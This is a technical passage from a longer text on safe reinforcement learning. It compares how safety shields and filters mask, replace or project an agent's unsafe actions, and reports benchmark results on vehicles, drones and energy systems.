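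A finite-state shield has the same weakness. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve, the shield wins if the environment does anything the model rules out, because a shield cannot be designed to handle events that its model excludes. Their proof therefore guarantees that the rule holds only until the environment departs from the model.

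## What happens to an action that fails

A checker only accepts or rejects actions. When the car from the braking example is 20 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s and the agent proposes an acceleration of 2 m/s², the checker rejects it, but the car still has to do something for the next second. Krasowski and colleagues sort the options into masking, replacement and projection. All three are equally safe because the car executes only accepted actions. They differ in how much computation they need and in which actions the agent can try, which affects how well it learns.

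### Masking

Masking removes the rejected actions before the agent chooses. If there are finitely many actions, the software sets the probability of each rejected one to zero and scales up the others until they sum to 1:

π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) · π(a | s) / Σ φ(s, b) · π(b | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to action a in state s, φ is the checker, and the sum runs over all actions b. Suppose the car can only choose accelerations of −5, −2, 0 and 2 m/s², and the policy gives them probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The checker rejects 2 m/s². The other three probabilities add up to 60%, so dividing each by 0.6 gives 17%, 33% and 50%. Software can mask a language model's options for the next token in the same way.

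Algorithms that learn the value of each action must also apply the mask when they update their estimates. Q-learning updates its estimate for one action using the value of the best action in the next state, and it must choose that best action from the accepted ones only. Otherwise, an inflated estimate for an acceleration that the car will never execute could distort the values of the actions it does execute.

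Masking requires checking each action at every step, unless the designer has computed a table in advance, as for the drone in the wind. The checker also has to find most of the safe actions. If it can verify only one or two in the time available, the agent has almost nothing to explore. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, masking is simple to add to algorithms that have a masked version, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and deep Q-learning, but can be difficult to add to others.

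With continuous actions the checker cannot test infinitely many candidates one by one, so it has to describe the accepted set as a shape. Krasowski and colleagues proposed a simple method for this case, which shrinks the full range of actions linearly onto the accepted range:

executed action = (a − min A) · (max A_φ − min A_φ) / (max A − min A) + min A_φ

A is the full range, here −5 to 3, and A_φ is the accepted range, −5 to 0. For a = 2, the formula gives 7 × 5/8 − 5 = −0.625, so the car brakes gently. The method formally requires both ranges to have the same centre. The car's ranges do not, but the formula still maps every proposed action into the accepted range.

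Rescaling also changes proposals that were already safe. If the agent proposes 0, the car brakes at 1.875 m/s². The agent can still reach every accepted action, but it has to learn which action each proposal produces in each state, because the accepted range shifts as the car moves.

### Replacement

Replacement lets the agent propose anything and swaps the action only if it fails:

executed action = a if φ(s, a) = 1, and ψ(s) otherwise

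The replacement function ψ usually returns either a failsafe action or a random accepted one. In the braking example, failsafe replacement executes −5, and random replacement draws a number between −5 and 0, with an average of −2.5. Replacement works for both discrete and continuous actions.

Replacing a failed action also often takes the least computation. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that methods which correct an action afterwards need to find only one safe action, while masking needs the whole set. With a failsafe controller, the computation needed to find a replacement does not depend on the number of actions. Krasowski and colleagues consider this approach the only feasible choice in complicated scenes with little time to compute. Random replacement needs either the set of accepted actions or repeated draws until one passes.

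Some designs keep more of what the agent proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. A 2021 method by Shao and colleagues, covered in the survey, draws several random actions close to the rejected one and executes the nearest that passes the check. If none passes, it executes a failsafe action.

### Projection

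Projection executes the accepted action closest to the proposed one:

executed action = the â that minimises dist(a, â), subject to φ(s, â) = 1

For the car, this is an acceleration of 0, the largest that passes. Projection needs a sensible measure of distance, so it suits continuous actions such as accelerations and steering angles. Discrete actions may have no such measure. For example, it is unclear whether "brake" is closer to "change lane" or to "hold speed".

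The computer has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. With a control barrier function and ordinary distance, this is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. A predictive filter takes longer because it has to search for the plan whose first action is closest to the proposed one. Cheng and colleagues (2019) reduced the work by training a small neural network to predict the correction. With the predicted correction applied, the action often passes the check straight away, and the solver runs only when it does not.

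In theory, the projection problem always has a solution if the car is in a safe state, but Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors sometimes left the solver without one. A system that uses projection therefore also needs a fallback, such as the previous plan or a failsafe controller.

### How each intervention changes exploration

In the example with four possible accelerations, the policy proposes the unsafe one 40% of the time. The table shows how often the car executes each acceleration under each intervention.

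| Acceleration (m/s²) | Policy's proposal | Masking | Random replacement | Failsafe replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 10% | 17% | 23% | 50% | 10% |
| −2 | 20% | 33% | 33% | 20% | 20% |
| 0 | 30% | 50% | 43% | 30% | 70% |
| 2 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Masking keeps the relative probabilities of the accepted actions, so holding the speed is still three times as likely as full braking. Projection moves every rejected proposal to the boundary of the accepted set, so the agent repeatedly tries the boundary action and learns relatively little about the interior. Failsafe replacement similarly makes the agent repeat full braking. Random replacement divides the rejected 40% evenly among the accepted actions, which helps the agent explore but ignores what it has learned. Even a strong preference for gentle braking over full braking has no influence on a step where the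 checker replaces the action.

The intervention also affects what the car can do next. The earlier calculation of which accelerations are safe gives a different range for each state the car might be in after one second:

| Intervention | Executed (m/s²) | Accepted range one second later (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Failsafe replacement | −5 | −5 to 2.81 |
| Random replacement, average draw | −2.5 | −5 to −0.99 |
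| Masking by rescaling | −0.625 | −5 to −3.97 |
| Projection | 0 | −5 only |

Projection changes the agent's action the least but leaves the car with no choice at the next step. Krasowski and colleagues found in experiments that a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly shrank the accepted set to almost nothing. They suggest projecting to a point slightly inside the boundary. If the car braked at 1 m/s² instead of holding its speed, the range a second later would be −5 to −3.36.

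### What the agent records after an intervention

The agent learns from records of the form (state, action, next state, reward). After replacement or projection there are two candidates for the action, the one the agent proposed and the one the car executed. Suppose the reward is the distance covered in metres. The agent proposes 2, projection turns this into 0, and the car covers 10 m. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record this:

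- **Proposed action:** action 2, reward 10.
- **Proposed action with a penalty:** action 2, reward 10 minus a penalty of, say, 3.
- **Executed action:** action 0, reward 10.
- **Both:** one record with action 2 and reward 7, and another with action 0 and reward 10.

The next state is the real one in every case, 10 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s.

Recording the executed action correctly describes what happened, but the policy did not choose that action. Off-policy algorithms can still learn from it, but for on-policy algorithms it fits better to record the proposed action. The drawback of recording the proposed action is that if the agent proposes an acceleration of 2 but holds its speed instead, it attributes the result to the acceleration. With projection, it also gets the same result for proposing 1 or 3, a problem that *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls action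 aliasing.

With discrete masking, the proposed action is always the one executed, so there is no choice about which to record. With continuous rescaling, the agent should record the action it proposed. Rescaling changes nearly every action, so recording the rescaled actions would make the data inconsistent with the policy throughout.

The published advice mostly favours training on the executed action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends tying the reward to the action the shield chose. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic, the network that estimates values, on the executed action, not only on the unsafe proposal. The experimental results are less uniform.

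### The benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues

The survey by Krasowski and colleagues lists several comparisons, each on a single application. Ceusters and colleagues found that failsafe replacement performed better than random replacement in managing an energy system. Brosowsky and colleagues found that masking learned slightly faster than projection in adaptive cruise control. Wang got worse results from masking than from projection in motion planning for cars, but the masked agent had only three possible actions.

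Krasowski and colleagues tested all three interventions on two tasks: balancing a pendulum upright, and holding the six-variable drone from the previous section at a fixed point while random disturbances pushed it.

They trained agents with two on-policy variants of PPO, one with continuous actions and one with discrete actions, and with the off-policy algorithms TD3, SAC and DQN. They combined random replacement and projection with all four records, failsafe replacement with the two that use the proposed action, and masking with the proposed action alone. They also trained agents without a checker. They ran every combination with ten random seeds, for a total of about 1,200 training runs. All the checkers on a task used the same invariant set, so any difference in performance came from the intervention, the record or the algorithm.

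They measured the reward, the number of safety violations and the intervention rate. For replacement and projection, the intervention rate is the share of steps on which the checker changed the action. For masking, they had to use a substitute based on the size of the set of accepted actions, so its rate is not directly comparable with the other two.

No agent with a checker ever broke the rule. In test episodes on the drone task after training, the unchecked agents using continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC had violation rates of 94% to 96%. The unchecked agent using discrete PPO had none, and its reward of −0.11 was as good as the best result for that algorithm with a checker. (All rewards in this task are negative, and values closer to 0 are better.)

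Averaged over the five algorithms, random replacement earned more reward on the drone task than projection or masking, and it intervened less. Individual results varied a lot, as these for three of the five variants show. In each case the agent recorded its proposed action without a penalty.

| Algorithm | Random replacement | Failsafe replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 | −0.27 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
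| PPO, discrete actions | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

A different intervention comes first in each row. The standard deviations for PPO are between 0.06 and 0.16, so many of the gaps between methods are no larger than the spread within one method. The pendulum task was too easy to separate the methods, and most combinations reached nearly the same reward.

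The choice of what to record made a clearer difference. On average, recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, for both replacement and projection. A small constant penalty was enough. Recording the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that this is because replacement changes the action more, so the policy is less likely to have chosen the recorded action itself.

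Recording executed actions did the most damage with PPO, an on-policy algorithm. When discrete PPO with random replacement was trained this way, its reward was −0.42 and the checker still overrode 82% of its actions after training. With the penalty, the reward was −0.11 and the checker overrode almost none. For TD3, which is off-policy, recording executed actions gave −0.18 and the penalty gave −0.21. So learning from the executed action is reasonable with off-policy algorithms, but it can ruin training with an on-policy one.

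Krasowski and colleagues expect their results to carry over to real systems, because engineers often reduce a complex system to a simple model with an added disturbance. That argument is convincing for the checker, which can use a simplified model, but less convincing for learning, because the agent still has to handle the full system.

Both tasks also reward the agent for staying near a point in the middle of the safe region. A random safe action does little harm there, and a correction that keeps the drone away from the boundary usually helps with the task. If the best action is at the boundary, as for a car trying to arrive quickly, random replacement could do much more harm. The comparison also put continuous masking at a disadvantage, since the rescaling method could only use box-shaped accepted sets around the centre of the action range. Krasowski and colleagues call for tests on more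 complex tasks before drawing stronger conclusions.

### Newer forms of continuous masking

A box often describes the accepted set poorly. On a drone, for example, the safe thrust for one rotor depends on the thrust of the others. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) develops three masks for convex accepted sets, which have no dents or holes.

The ray mask pulls each action towards the centre c of the accepted set:

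executed action = c + (ℓ_φ / ℓ) · (a − c)

Here ℓ_φ is the distance from c to the edge of the accepted set in the direction of a, and ℓ is the distance to the edge of the full action range. For the car, c is −2.5, ℓ_φ is 2.5 and ℓ is 5.5. The proposal of 2 becomes −2.5 + (2.5/5.5) × 4.5, or about −0.45.

The generator mask works only with zonotopes, the flat-sided shapes from the previous section. The agent picks a list u of numbers between −1 and 1, and the system executes c + Gu, which always lies in the zonotope with centre c and matrix G. This takes little compute, but the agent has to output one number for every column of G, and G may have far more columns than the system has controls.

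The distributional mask works like masking for discrete actions. It sets the policy's probability density to zero outside the accepted set and scales up the rest. This leaves the relative probability densities of accepted actions unchanged, but sampling from the resulting distribution is difficult.

Stolz and colleagues compared the masks with random replacement on four tasks, training PPO agents with ten seeds for each configuration. In Seeker, the agent moves across a plane to a goal while avoiding an obstacle. In two other tasks, it stabilises a drone. In Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot must walk without exceeding a limit on its total power. The table shows the average return after training.

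| Method | Seeker | 2D drone | 3D drone | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not run |

Random replacement did about as well as the masks on the drone tasks but far worse on the others. This supports the suspicion that the earlier benchmark favoured replacement because both its tasks were about stabilisation.

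Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking does better when the accepted set is not too small. That set covered 70% of the action range in Seeker and 25% to 28% in the drone tasks. Walker2D does not fit this explanation, since only about 8% of its actions respect the power limit, yet masking won by the widest margin there. A likelier reason for that result is that random replacement overrides over 90% of an untrained agent's proposals, so the agent's choices hardly affect what the robot does.

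The distributional mask has no Walker2D results because it made training about 170 times slower than with no mask. The generator mask made training 1.6 times slower, replacement 2.5 times and the ray mask 2.7 times. The generator mask needed 36 outputs to control six joints, which probably explains why it did worse than the ray mask on Walker2D. It did better in preliminary runs with only 12 outputs.

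Another weakness of the distributional mask was its effect on PPO's policy updates, which depend on how likely the executed action was. Stolz and colleagues approximated this with the probability from before the mask, which can be badly wrong. Suppose the car's policy is a bell curve centred on 2 m/s² with a standard deviation of 1. Only about 2.3% of its proposals are at or below 0, so a mask that allows only those has to multiply their density by about 44. An update that ignores this factor can push the policy in the wrong direction.

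In *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025) estimate the factor by enclosing the accepted set between two boxes, for which an exact formula exists. They tested PPO and SAC on Seeker and a drone task. With the uncorrected probabilities, both algorithms struggled on Seeker in two dimensions and failed to learn it in three. With the correction, they learned it in two dimensions and earned higher returns in three. The correction usually helped on the drone task too, although PPO with one type of accepted set did slightly better without it.

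The same paper gives a faster way to draw actions. The software first draws from the original policy until an action passes, which would take 44 attempts on average for the bell curve above. If the first 100 attempts fail, it switches to a random walk inside the accepted set, which is slower but certain to finish in a predictable time.

The distributional mask can also handle an accepted set that is split into separate pieces. For example, a car approaching an obstacle may be able to pass on the left or the right but not go straight. The ray mask fails here because the centre lies in the forbidden middle. If each piece is convex, the software can pick a piece in proportion to its probability and then draw an action from that piece.

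Other masks suit rules about how fast a command may change. *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (2026) calculates how far each control may move up or down from its previous value, then squashes the agent's output into that range. If the car is braking at 1 m/s² and its acceleration may change by at most 2 m/s² per step, the agent can choose any acceleration between −3 and 1 m/s². This is quick to compute, but separate ranges for each control cannot express a limit on several controls combined.

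### When projection meets the ray mask

Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared projection and the ray mask on a pendulum, a drone and a household energy system, in which the agent runs a battery and a heat pump as cheaply as possible. They trained agents with PPO, SAC and SHAC, using ten seeds for each combination. SHAC calculates directly from the simulator's equations how a small change in the action would change the reward.

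Neither intervention was better overall. On the energy system, PPO earned an average return of −2,293 with projection and −339,006 with the ray mask. SAC did better with the ray mask, averaging −1,843 compared with −150,179 for projection. These averages exclude runs that never learned the task, including three of the ten PPO runs with projection. Walter and colleagues tuned the algorithms' settings without a checker and reused them for the checked runs, so better tuning might prevent some of the failures.

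With SHAC on the pendulum, two of the ten runs with projection got stuck, but none with the ray mask did. The pendulum has only one control, so projection moves slightly different rejected actions to the same point on the boundary, which gives the algorithm no information on how to improve. A penalty that grew with the size of the correction reduced the stuck runs to one and mostly brought performance up to the level of unchecked training.

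On the pendulum, projection made training 4.5 to 5.1 times slower than training without a checker, and the ray mask made it 7.5 to 9.9 times slower. The ray mask took longer because the software first had to compute the centre of the accepted set in every state. It is much faster when the centre is known in advance.

### Choosing an intervention

Masking is the natural choice when the agent has a short list of discrete actions. It requires one check per action, leaves the agent's preferences intact and avoids the question of which action to record. If the learning algorithm has no masked version, random replacement is easy to add.

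With continuous actions, failsafe replacement with a small penalty is a good starting point. It was among the best methods in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, and any checker that plans a fallback manoeuvre has already computed the replacement. But the correction can be far larger than the mistake. If the agent in the braking example proposes accelerating at 0.1 m/s², the car brakes as hard as it can, while projection would change the acceleration by only 0.1 m/s². In tasks where the best action often lies near the boundary, projection or a mask is worth the extra computation.

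Projection makes most sense when the designer already has a control barrier function or a predictive filter. It needs a penalty more than replacement does, and it also needs a fallback for when the solver fails. The ray and generator masks are promising if the software can quickly compute a convex accepted set (for the generator mask, a zonotope), but the results on the energy system show that how well they work may depend on the learning algorithm. The distributional mask is mainly useful when the accepted set is in separate pieces, and only when there are few controls.

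For replacement and projection, the safest default is to record the action the agent proposed, with a penalty. Krasowski and colleagues warn that the penalty may need careful tuning in other tasks, and that it could fail if the agent learns to avoid interventions without doing its job, for instance by parking the car.

With any type of intervention, the rate at which the checker overrides actions is worth tracking, and it should fall as the agent learns. If it stays high, the fallback controller or the solver is making many of the decisions, and the reward is a poor measure of the policy. In the benchmark, lower intervention rates often went together with higher rewards. With continuous PPO and random replacement on the drone, for example, the checker overrode 86% of actions when the agent recorded executed actions, with a reward of −0.43, and 10% when it used the penalty, with a reward of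 −0.28. Walter and colleagues also found more interventions in runs that failed to converge.

A high correction rate does not always mean poor performance. After training, SAC with projection still needed a correction on about half of its steps, yet its reward of −0.20 was not far below the −0.15 it reached with random replacement, where the rate was 5%. An agent that keeps proposing actions just past the boundary needs constant corrections, but each one is tiny. Developers should therefore log the size of the corrections as well as their number. The ray mask and linear rescaling change safe actions too, so counting changed actions is useless for these methods. Counting proposals outside the accepted set is also useless, because the agent has no reason to stay inside it.

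## How corrections change what the agent learns

A correction keeps the car from hitting the obstacle, but it can remove information that the agent needs in order to improve. In the braking example, projection turns proposals of 1, 2 and 3 m/s² into an acceleration of 0. The car covers 10 m and reaches the same next state in all three cases, so if the reward is the distance covered, all three proposals receive a reward of 10.

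### Action aliasing

This is action aliasing, which Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues analyse in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Most algorithms for continuous actions improve a policy in small steps. They estimate whether a slightly higher or lower action would earn more, then shift the policy in that direction. The algorithm detects no difference between proposals of 1 and 3, so it doesn't move the agent back towards the accepted actions. The agent could keep proposing 2 even if gentle braking would earn a higher return.

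The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the square of the correction:

reward = task reward − w · (proposed action − executed action)²

With a weight w of 1, the three proposals no longer earn the same:

| Proposed (m/s²) | Executed (m/s²) | Task reward | Penalty | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Whenever the agent's proposal is above 0, lowering it slightly now earns more reward. This incentive is strongest for the worst proposals and disappears at 0, where the checker stops intervening. A constant penalty of 3 would give all three proposals a reward of 7, so the agent would have to try an accepted action by chance to learn that it avoids the penalty. A small constant penalty was enough in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, but *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano,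 Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) reports its best results on a drone with the squared correction as the penalty.

If the agent has several controls, projection hides only some of the differences between proposals. Suppose the car also steers, and the checker limits only the acceleration. Proposals that differ in steering still have different results, so the agent can learn to steer even while its acceleration doesn't improve. Where two limits meet at a corner of the accepted set, projection can hide differences in both controls.

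### The checker in the environment or in the policy

Many algorithms train two neural networks together, an actor that serves as the policy and a critic that estimates the value of states or actions. Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of adding projection to such an algorithm.

The environment design treats the checker as part of the world outside the agent. The agent proposes an action and receives a reward, and the critic rates the proposed action. The learning algorithm needs no changes. The policy design makes projection the last layer of the policy, so the policy always outputs an accepted action and the critic rates the executed action. To update the network, the algorithm has to calculate how a small change in the proposal would change the executed action.

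For a policy that names a single action in each state, the two designs change a network parameter θ in proportion to

- environment design: dπ/dθ · dq/da
- policy design: dπ/dθ · dΦ/da · dq/dâ

Here π is the network's proposal, Φ is the projection, q is the critic's estimate, a is the proposed action and â is the executed one. Suppose the agent proposes an acceleration of 2 m/s², the car executes 0, and braking slightly would be better, so the value falls by 3 for each extra m/s² at â = 0.

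In the environment design, a perfect critic gives every proposal above 0 the same value, so its slope dq/da is zero and the update is zero. In the policy design, the critic has the correct slope of −3, but the executed action stays at 0 whether the agent proposes 1.9 or 2.1. The slope of the projection, dΦ/da, is therefore zero, and multiplying it by −3 gives an update of zero.

With several controls, dΦ/da becomes a matrix called the Jacobian, which describes how each executed control responds to each proposed one. For the car with steering, it is

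| | Proposed steering | Proposed acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Executed steering | 1 | 0 |
| Executed acceleration | 0 | 0 |

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it preserves. This matrix has rank 1 instead of 2, because it preserves changes in steering and erases changes in acceleration.

In practice, the two designs differ because a real critic is never perfect. A neural network tends to smooth the sharp bend at 0, which can leave a small slope above 0 that points the agent in the right direction. But the zero in the Jacobian is exact regardless of the critic's quality, so Markgraf and colleagues expect aliasing to do more damage in the policy design.

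### When the designs are equivalent

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value of every state is the same in both designs. In each, the state leads to a proposal, the proposal to an executed action, and the executed action to the next state and reward. The designs differ only in which of these steps belong to the agent and which to the environment. But the proof applies to optimal policies, which training rarely finds.

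A more practical result covers algorithms such as A2C, which choose actions at random from a learned distribution and whose critic rates only states. After each step, A2C calculates how much better things went than expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V is the critic's estimate of a state's value. The formula contains no action, so it is the same whether the critic evaluates the proposed action or the executed one. The two designs therefore make identical updates throughout training and end with the same policy.

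This relies on an earlier proof by Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*. Projection moves a range of proposed actions onto the boundary of the safe set, so the executed actions no longer have an ordinary probability density. Gros and colleagues show that the algorithm can avoid this problem by using the probability of the proposed action and the value of the action the car took. The update is then correct on average, which supports the advice to record proposed actions with on-policy algorithms.

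Random sampling can also help the agent overcome aliasing. If its proposals follow a bell curve centred on 1 m/s² with a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of them are below 0 and pass unchanged, so the agent can compare their results with those of the corrected proposals. If the curve is centred on 3, only about one proposal in 700 passes unchanged, and the agent learns very slowly.

Projection causes a different problem for Q-learning. Suppose the estimated values are 3 for full braking at −5, 8 for braking at −2, 6 for holding the speed and 9 for accelerating at 2. The 9 is a guess, since the car has never executed that action. An agent that picks the action with the highest value and then projects it holds its speed, although braking at −2 has a higher estimated value. Gros and colleagues recommend choosing the best action from the accepted ones, as masking does.

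### Remedies for the policy design

Adding a penalty to the reward does not fix the policy design, because the algorithm still multiplies the critic's gradient by a Jacobian that erases it. The penalty's gradient has to reach the proposed action without passing through the projection. Markgraf and colleagues tested two ways to do this.

An existing method adds the squared correction to the policy's training loss. This lowers a proposed action from 2 to 0 but no further, because the correction is zero from that point on. The added term also doesn't account for later steps.

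Markgraf and colleagues propose training a second critic that estimates the total of all present and future penalties. In the braking example, holding the speed incurs no penalty now, but one second later the checker accepts only −5 m/s². If the agent then proposes −3, the correction is 2 and the penalty is 4. If the car brakes at 1 m/s² first, the checker accepts anything from −5 to −3.36 a second later, and the penalty for the same proposal is only 0.13. Training with the penalty critic therefore favours early braking and can move the policy into the interior of the accepted set. In the environment design, a penalty in the reward has the same effect.

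Other methods change the calculation itself. *Escaping from Zero Gradient* (2021) searches for better actions within the accepted set and separates this search from updating the policy's parameters. *SAGE* (2026), on robots that work alongside people, replaces the exact projection in training with a softer one that weighs the size of the correction against the size of the violation. With a violation weight of 3, the softer projection would move the car's proposed acceleration of 2 only to 0.5. A proposal of 2.1 would become 0.525, so the slope is 0.25 instead of zero. An acceleration of 0.5 still breaks the rule, so such a system needs a strict check before execution.

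Gros and colleagues show that leaving out the Jacobian, which means updating the policy as if the projection were not there, generally biases the update. *SAFTER* (2026) includes a variant of this kind for comparison. In the example above, this update would work, because the slope of −3 would lower the proposal from 2. But if the value rises with acceleration at the boundary, as it might when the car is rewarded for arriving sooner, the same update raises the proposal from 2 towards 3, and the car still executes 0.

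### Which design learned better

Markgraf and colleagues compared the designs on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a drone, steering a robot to a goal with at least one obstacle in the way, and an energy task using the household system from the comparison by Walter and colleagues. They used A2C and TD3, an algorithm whose policy outputs a single action. For each combination, they trained seven agents and tested each on ten random seeds. They tried every remedy with weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2.

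The table shows the average return with TD3, using the best of the four weights for each remedy.

| Task | Environment design | Environment, reward penalty | Policy design | Policy, direct penalty | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
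| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without remedies, the environment design was clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where the policy design was slightly better. Several runs with the policy design never converged. With remedies, at least one version of the policy design matched or beat the penalised environment design on each task.

The penalty critic did best on tasks such as balancing, where safer actions mostly also perform better. In the navigation task, the shortest route runs close to the obstacles, so the best action is usually on the boundary of the safe set, and the direct penalty did better than the critic.

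The comparison somewhat favours the remedies, since the table shows the best of four attempts for each. Results also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations mostly from 5 to 20. The failures of the unmodified policy design are too large and consistent to be chance, but the differences between the remedies are less certain.

Training also takes much longer with the policy design, because the software has to calculate how the projection changes with the proposal. It took about 3.6 times as long as with the environment design in the navigation task, 6 times as long for the pendulum, and 12 times as long for the drone and the energy system. The remedies hardly changed this. The environment design is therefore the sensible place to start, and the policy design makes sense when its better results justify the extra computation.

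With A2C, both designs gave the same results, as the proof implies. The penalty raised the average return from −177 to −25 on the pendulum and from −66 to −50 on the drone. It helped only slightly on the energy task, and on the navigation task every penalty weight made the result worse.

### When learning stops altogether

Aliasing can also be severe in the environment design. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with SAC to balance a pole on a moving cart. Four of ten runs never learned the task, with returns between 8 and 32, compared with about 136 for the others. In one failed run, the filter turned 55% of the action range into a single action, and the critic's estimate varied by less than 0.001 across the full range, compared with 1.14 in a successful run. SAC samples its actions randomly, but this didn't help because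 the policy follows the slope of the critic's estimate, which was almost flat.

A penalty with a weight of 0.3 fixed all four runs and did not affect the others. With a weight of 1, one run recovered only partially. Kushwaha and Biron divide each correction by half the width of the action range before squaring it. For the car, half the range is 4 m/s², so the penalty for a correction of 2 m/s² would be 0.3 × (2/4)² = 0.075. Without this scaling, it would be 1.2. Weights from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

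They also tested a common mixture of the two designs, in which the critic learns from executed actions but rates the actor's raw proposals. When the checker corrects a proposal, the critic trains only on the corrected action, so it may have to rate proposals unlike anything it saw in training. Even with the penalty, one of ten runs failed. The mixture was also about six times slower in their experiments, because the software had to solve a projection problem for every action used in a value update. Training the critic on executed actions is therefore safe only if the actor's proposals also pass through the projection before the critic rates them.

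### Training a drone with its filter

Developers sometimes train a policy without a checker and add one afterwards. The policy then meets corrections that it never experienced in training. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues studied what happens when a drone's predictive safety filter is already part of the training. They made three changes, separately and in combination:

- The filter corrects unsafe actions during training.
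- The reward includes a penalty for the squared correction.
- Each episode starts from a state in which the filter can find a safe plan.

The last change rules out starting in one of the dangerous states described earlier, such as flying towards the edge of the permitted region too fast to stop.

In simulation, the drone had five seconds to fly a three-dimensional figure of eight. The permitted region was 5% smaller than the path, so the drone could not follow the path exactly. The researchers trained five PPO agents for each configuration and tested them from 100 safe starting states. The returns and rates of control changes below come from tests with the filter on, even for agents trained without it. A lower rate of control changes means smoother flight.

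| Training | Return (maximum 250) | Rate of control changes | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| All three changes, weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| All three changes, weight 1 | 214.1 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, weight 10 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
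| All three changes, weight 100 | 202.4 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

The filter nearly eliminated violations during training. The remaining 0.22% occurred because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let the filter exceed its limits slightly, with a penalty, when it could not find a plan within them. They recorded no violations in the tests with the filter on.

Final performance improved less. The best return was 7% higher than without any penalty, but only about 2% higher than with a well-chosen penalty for violations and no filter in training. That gain is small compared with a standard deviation of about 14. The main benefit of training with the filter is safety during training, and an ordinary penalty can provide much of the improvement in the final policy.

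The agents also learned from less experience. With filtering and safe starting states, they reached 80% of their final return ten times faster than with standard training and passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps. But with all three changes, each step took five times as long to compute, so reaching a return of 200 in simulation would take about twice as much computing time. Using fewer steps matters more on a physical robot, where each step takes real time and a crash can end the experiment.

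For the real flights, the agents trained in a more detailed simulator, and each then flew a flat figure of eight five times on a small Crazyflie drone. The agent trained with the filter and a correction weight of 1 had an average return of 316 out of 375, compared with 312 for the agent trained with a violation penalty of 1 and no filter, and 264 for the agent trained with neither filter nor penalty. As in simulation, the penalty alone gave most of the improvement over the plain agent. The filter added only about 14% to the computing time per training step, because the detailed simulator was already slow.

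The filter's guarantee was weaker here because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues designed it for model errors up to 0.052. Errors sometimes reached 0.127, but they considered the larger ones outliers. When the simulation also included random changes to the drone and added noise, the agent with the filter broke a limit in 2.7% to 11.9% of training steps, depending on the penalty weight. Without the filter, it broke a limit in 47.7% of steps with no penalty and 14.3% with the violation penalty.

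### Chattering

Corrections can also make a machine oscillate. Suppose a car follows a lorry, and its policy accelerates whenever the filter permits it. The car closes the gap until the filter makes it brake, then the gap opens and the cycle repeats. This oscillation, which engineers call chattering, wastes energy. It can also threaten safety, because engineers usually measure a model's errors during smoother movement, and rapid changes of control may cause larger errors than the filter allows for.

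Penalising corrections in training reduces chattering, since the policy learns to stop pushing against the boundary. In the real flights, a penalty weight of 10 lowered the rate of control changes from 237 for the plain agent to 154, a 35% reduction. A weight of 1 gave the best return but reduced the rate by only 16%. The agent with the violation penalty flew most smoothly, with a rate of 144.

A designer can also change the filter. An ordinary predictive filter makes the smallest possible correction at the current step, even if this means a much larger one shortly afterwards. In *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023), the same three researchers minimise the total of the corrections over the next M steps:

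Σ w(j) · (predicted proposal at step j − planned action at step j)²

The sum runs from j = 0 to M − 1, and the weights w(j) can give later corrections less influence. The filter predicts the proposals by running the policy on its model of the drone, so it intervenes earlier and more gently. On a real Crazyflie, increasing M from 1 to 10 reduced the oscillation near the boundary from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm and preserved the safety guarantee. Another method penalises every rapid change of control, but it also alters actions that are already safe.

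### Warning signs during training

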